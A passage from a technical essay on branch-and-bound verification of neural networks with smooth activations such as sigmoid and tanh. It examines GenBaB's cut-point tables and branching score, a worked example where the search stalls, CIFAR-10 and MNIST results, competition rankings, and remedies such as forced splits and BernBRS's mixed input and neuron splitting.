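Step 3 leaves the intervals of all other neurons unchanged. Shi and colleagues adopt this shortcut from Beta-CROWN to save time. In a network with 900 hidden neurons, recomputing every interval would require up to 1,800 extra bounds per region, two for each neuron, whereas the output needs only one.

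### Cut points from a table

No cut makes tanh linear, so GenBaB looks for the cut that gives the tightest linear bounds. For each possible cut, it adds the areas between the upper and lower lines on the two sides, then chooses the cut with the smallest total.

For tanh on [0, 5], the area between a chord below the curve and a midpoint tangent above it is 2.43 before any cut. Cutting at the midpoint, 2.5, reduces the total area to 0.90, and VeriNet's cut at 0.549 reduces it to 1.09. The best cut is near 1.4 and reduces it to 0.42.

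GenBaB computes these cuts before the search and stores them in a table. Building the table took 49 seconds for the sigmoid and 55 seconds for tanh, and GenBaB reuses it for every property of the network. The table covers intervals with endpoints between −5 and 5, in steps of 0.01. During the search, GenBaB uses the entry closest to the actual interval, or cuts at the midpoint if the table gives no valid cut.

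If the search cuts a neuron infinitely often, the width of its interval tends to zero, as convergence requires, provided that the cut points lie on the same grid as the endpoints. A table cut is then at least 0.01 from both endpoints of its entry. Each actual endpoint within the table's range is at most 0.005 from the entry's endpoint, and one outside the range is even farther from the cut. Every table cut therefore leaves at least 0.005 on each side. An interval of width W can have at most W/0.005 table cuts on a path, and every other cut halves it.

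### Estimating the benefit of a split

Computing the true output bound for every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB uses a score called Bound Propagation with Shortcuts. For each possible split, it updates the lines of the affected neuron and propagates the output bound back to that neuron's layer. It then uses the linear functions stored in step 1 to write the bound directly in terms of the inputs, and takes the minimum over the input box as an estimate of the child's output bound.

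An earlier score for ReLU networks stops one layer before the split neuron and drops the remaining linear terms. The new score is more accurate because it keeps these terms, but it is still an estimate and relies on linear functions computed before any splits.

### The stall

Suppose the search splits only the first neuron of the two-neuron example and always keeps the part just to the right of 0. The second neuron keeps its stored interval, [−1, 1]. The table shows the bounds with the best possible lines and multipliers. In the last column, the search also splits the second neuron at 0 and keeps the part with z₂ ≥ 0.

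| Interval of z₁ | Bound with z₂ in [−1, 1] | Bound after cutting z₂ at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1] | −0.032 | −0.032 |
| [0, 0.5] | −0.005 | 0.036 |
| [0, 0.25] | −0.005 | 0.048 |
| [0, 0.125] | −0.005 | 0.050 |

Unless neuron 2 is split, the bound stays at −0.005 however narrow the interval of z₁ becomes. Every region on this path contains the input x = 0, where any upper line for tanh on [−1, 1] is at least 0.0546. The bound is therefore at most 0.05 − 0.0546 = −0.0046. Better multipliers cannot lift it past this limit, because they never raise a bound above the relaxation's value at an input inside the region.

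Cutting neuron 2 once at 0 ends the stall. The part with z₂ ≤ 0 contains only x = 0, where the bound is 0.05. The other part has a positive bound once z₁ lies in [0, 0.5]. Refreshing the interval of neuron 2 gives the same bounds, because the constraints on z₁ also limit x and therefore z₂.

The failure extends beyond inputs near 0. If the search never splits neuron 2, it cannot settle any region that contains an input between about −0.86 and 0.025, where the upper envelope lies more than 0.05 above tanh. These inputs make up 44% of the box. At x = −0.458, the bound can never exceed −0.059, its value at the root.

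Storing intervals does not by itself cause a stall, because the convergence proof for the linear program holds even when every neuron keeps its old interval until the search splits it. For a stall, the search must also neglect a neuron whose relaxation still matters, much as a box search can neglect a coordinate.

### Whether the score could neglect a neuron

With accurate estimates, the score would select neuron 2, because cutting it raises the bound and cutting neuron 1 does not. Inaccurate estimates could lead to a worse selection. A simplified version of the score illustrates this. It estimates each child by plain bound propagation over the whole input box and adds the two estimates.

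When z₁ is in [0, 1] and neuron 2 is uncut, the simplified score correctly ranks cutting neuron 2 at 0 above cutting neuron 1 at 0.5. The estimates are −0.044 and 0.050 for the first cut, and −0.113 and −0.059 for the second. A search starting from the root would therefore avoid the stall.

But when z₁ is in [0, 0.5], the estimates are −0.157 and −0.113 for neuron 2, and −0.168 and −0.030 for a midpoint cut of neuron 1. Neuron 1's estimates have the higher sum, so the score selects neuron 1, as it does in every later region that ends at 0. All four estimates are values at x = −1, an input that the split constraints exclude.

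This shows a possible mechanism, but no source documents GenBaB's score neglecting a neuron forever. However, Shi and colleagues do not prove that GenBaB always returns to every neuron that matters, and they give no convergence theorem for smooth activations.

GenBaB also optimises its multipliers by gradient ascent, so even a search that returned to every neuron could stall if the ascent stopped too early, as in the earlier example with three steps.

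### Experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Shi and colleagues trained networks with several activation functions on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training, which includes perturbed images in the training data. The properties to be verified allow each pixel to change by up to 1/255. The team removed the images that simple bound propagation could verify and those on which an attack found a counterexample, then kept up to 100 of the remaining images per network. The time limit was 300 seconds per image.

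The table gives the number of verified images. "4 × 100" means four layers of 100 neurons. GeLU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Basic branching always cuts at the midpoint and uses the older ReLU score, adapted to other activations.

| Network | No branching | Basic branching | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid 4 × 100 | 28 | 34 | 58 |
| Sigmoid 6 × 200 | 39 | 41 | 50 |
| Tanh 4 × 100 | 25 | 34 | 49 |
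| Tanh 6 × 100 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Sine 4 × 100 | 4 | 9 | 60 |
| GeLU 4 × 100 | 44 | 64 | 82 |

Most of the gain over basic branching comes from the choice of neuron. With the new score and midpoint cuts, the search verified 57 images on the first sigmoid network and 48 on the first tanh network. Adding the table of cut points verified one more image on each, compared with four more for sine and eight more for GeLU. The small effect for sigmoid and tanh fits the theory, since a poor choice of neuron can make every cut useless, but midpoint cuts already shrink the intervals.

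The gains on MNIST were smaller. The MNIST networks came from earlier studies, and each was tested on the first 100 images. Branching raised the number verified from 62 to 71 on a sigmoid network with six layers of 100 neurons, and from 84 to 92 on a convolutional sigmoid network. The number stayed at 62 on the sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons and at 65 on the tanh network with six layers of 100 neurons.

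An attack found counterexamples for 8 of the 100 images on the first of these two networks and 6 on the second, which leaves 30 and 29 undecided. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds on these images are too loose for branching to overcome, possibly because the networks were not trained for robustness. This is plausible because a very negative bound needs many splits to become positive, even in a search that converges. But they do not report which neurons the search split, so neurons that were never split could also be the cause.

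Smooth splits sometimes add little when a network also contains ReLUs. On a small vision transformer, α,β-CROWN verified 1 image without branching, 47 when it split only ReLUs, and 49 with GenBaB. The attack left at most 67 images to verify. In a benchmark about power plant operation, one of the 23 properties was false. The search verified 16 of the others without branching, 21 with ReLU splits alone, and all 22 with GenBaB.

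### Recent competition results

α,β-CROWN also won the 2026 competition. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, its current description still lists GenBaB as the method for branching on general nonlinearities. The same description lists two methods that tighten the bounds with additional constraints, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. It mentions no convergence guarantee for smooth networks.

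The ranking is weak evidence about smooth networks, because it combines scores from all the benchmarks, most of which consist of ReLU networks. Some benchmarks, including those for distribution shift, database systems and power grids, have sigmoids alongside ReLUs, and the vision transformers contain other smooth operations.

The ranking also does not isolate the effect of splitting. SuperSimple, an entry that searches for counterexamples and then applies bound propagation without splitting, came ninth of 13. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a baseline that can show which benchmarks have become too easy.

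### What a timeout can show

A competition entry scores 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. A timeout, an error and an answer of "unknown" all score zero. This scoring is reasonable for comparing tools, but a stalled search gets the same score as one that would have finished a second after the limit.

A longer time limit does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a verifier processes 10,000 regions per second and a proof needs a complete binary tree of depth 30. The lowest level alone has about a billion regions, which would take about 30 hours to process. After 300 seconds, the verifier has processed three million regions and may still have a negative lowest bound, so the search can look the same as one that would never finish.

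A flat lowest bound does not prove that the search has stalled either. Splitting one region may leave another with nearly the same bound, so the lowest value can stay unchanged for a long time while the search makes progress. A more informative record would show, for each undecided path, how often the search cut each neuron and how large each relaxation gap still is. A neuron with a large gap and no recent cuts would be a reason to suspect a stall.

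For a network with one hidden layer, computing a lower bound on the output at a single input can confirm that a neglected neuron needs a cut. The input can be any point in the region, and the bound uses the envelopes for the neurons that the search no longer cuts and the true activation values for all the others. If the bound is zero or less, further cuts of the other neurons cannot settle the region while the stored intervals stay fixed. In the two-neuron example, the input x = 0 gives −0.005.

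### Forced splits

The most direct remedy is to let the score choose most splits but regularly halve the widest pre-activation interval on every path. These intervals form a box with one edge per neuron, so the argument for regular longest-edge cuts of an input box applies, and every interval shrinks to a point. If the multipliers come close enough to their optimum, the search then proves every property that holds with a positive margin.

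As with VeriNet, the forced splits could instead be applied to the neuron whose two lines are farthest apart, which avoids splitting wide intervals where tanh is almost flat.

Forced splits that do not improve any bound add unnecessary work. If one level in ten consists of such splits, a tree of depth 30 has three useless levels and can be eight times larger than necessary. Forcing splits less often would still guarantee convergence and add less work.

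ReLU verifiers already use something similar. When the main score is extremely small, they add a backup score based on the height of a neuron's upper line where the input is zero. In one test with 1,000 images, this raised the share verified from 45.6% to 46.2% with the older score, and from 46.0% to 46.2% with GenBaB's score. The formula is specific to ReLU, and Shi and colleagues leave a version for general nonlinearities to future work. The backup score does not guarantee that every neuron will eventually be chosen for another split, but a version based on the distance between a neuron's upper and lower lines could also serve as the rule for forced splits.

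### Refreshed bounds

Recomputing all the intermediate bounds lets a split of one neuron tighten the bounds on others. The recomputation must include the split constraints, or z₂ would get the interval [−1, 1] again in the two-neuron example. With a multiplier of 1 on the constraint x ≤ 0.5, z₂ = x is at most x + 1 · (0.5 − x) = 0.5.

Even an exact refresh does not guarantee convergence. Consider two independent copies of the example with inputs x and y in [−1, 1]:

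h(x, y) = tanh(x) − tanh(x) + tanh(y) − tanh(y) + 0.1.

The function always equals 0.1. If the search splits only the neurons that receive x, their errors can vanish, but constraints on x give no information about y. The other two neurons still contribute an error of 0.109, so the bound never exceeds −0.009. A forced split would eventually reach those two neurons.

A verifier could reduce the computation by refreshing the stored bounds only at intervals, or only for neurons with large gaps. A guarantee still requires forced splits, but refreshing may reduce the number of splits in practice.

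### Mixing input and hidden splits

Regularly splitting the input box across its longest edge would also restore convergence if the verifier recomputed all its bounds, but this is impractical with hundreds of inputs. A search that mixes neuron and input splits therefore needs a way to decide when an input split is worthwhile.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) describes such a rule for networks whose activations are Bernstein polynomials with trainable coefficients. The tool does not support sigmoid or tanh. It computes an inner and an outer approximation of the set of inputs that the network maps into a chosen output set. Each region combines an input box with an interval for every pre-activation, and the tool recomputes all of a region's intervals whenever it processes that region.

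BernBRS gives each neuron's upper and lower lines the same slope, so the gap between the upper and lower output bounds equals the sum of the neurons' contributions. Each neuron's contribution θ is the vertical distance between its lines multiplied by the size of its effect on the output. Unlike VeriNet's score, θ counts errors of both signs.

The tool estimates the benefit of a split as follows.

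- Halving a neuron's interval divides the distance between its lines by about four, so the gap falls by about 3θ/4.
- Halving an input's interval narrows every pre-activation interval that depends on it. If the input accounts for a share S of a pre-activation interval's width, that neuron's contribution falls by about θ(1 − (1 − S/2)²). The score of the input is the sum over all neurons.

BernBRS compares the best neuron with the best input and splits whichever scores higher. At the root of the two-neuron example, the same calculation gives θ = 0.109 for each neuron. An input split scores 0.164, compared with 0.082 for a hidden split, because the single input accounts for the full width of both intervals. This agrees with the earlier region counts of four with input splits and six with hidden splits.

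Whether an input split is better than a neuron split depends on the number of inputs. Suppose that all neurons contribute equally and all d inputs have equal shares. An input split then reduces each contribution by about θ/d, so it is better only if there are more than about 0.75d neurons. That threshold is about 13 neurons for 17 inputs and almost 600 for 784 pixels. Albool and Shoukry likewise expect input splits to work better in low dimension and neuron splits in high dimension. In their tests on a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, 99.6% of the splits were input splits.

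When a neuron wins, BernBRS often splits several at once. It samples inputs from the region and estimates the mean and standard deviation of each pre-activation. If the central interval, within four standard deviations of the mean, is less than half as wide as the stored interval, BernBRS can include the neuron in the split. One child restricts every chosen neuron to its central interval, and the others cover the tails. Splitting p neurons this way creates at most 2p + 1 children, whereas dividing each neuron's interval into three and taking every combination would create 3ᵖ. The tails contain very few inputs, but a verifier would still have to prove the property on them.

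On image classifiers, Albool and Shoukry compared BernBRS with a method that splits only inputs, giving both about the same running time. The input-only method made a median of 4,095 splits but certified none of the true set in any of 108 runs. BernBRS made about 400 splits and certified between 2% and 85% of the true set on average, depending on the network. BernBRS also differs in other ways, such as its steps for shrinking regions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of mixed splitting.

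Their theorem states that BernBRS terminates and that its answers are correct. BernBRS terminates because it limits the number of regions, and it can leave some undecided when it reaches that limit. Termination therefore does not imply that the gap would close in an unlimited search. BernBRS also narrows the input box one coordinate at a time, which can leave contradictory hidden splits undetected, as in the earlier example with three inputs.

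CORA, which placed sixth in the 2026 competition, splits inputs and neurons simultaneously. PyRAT, which placed third, splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLU neurons on larger networks.
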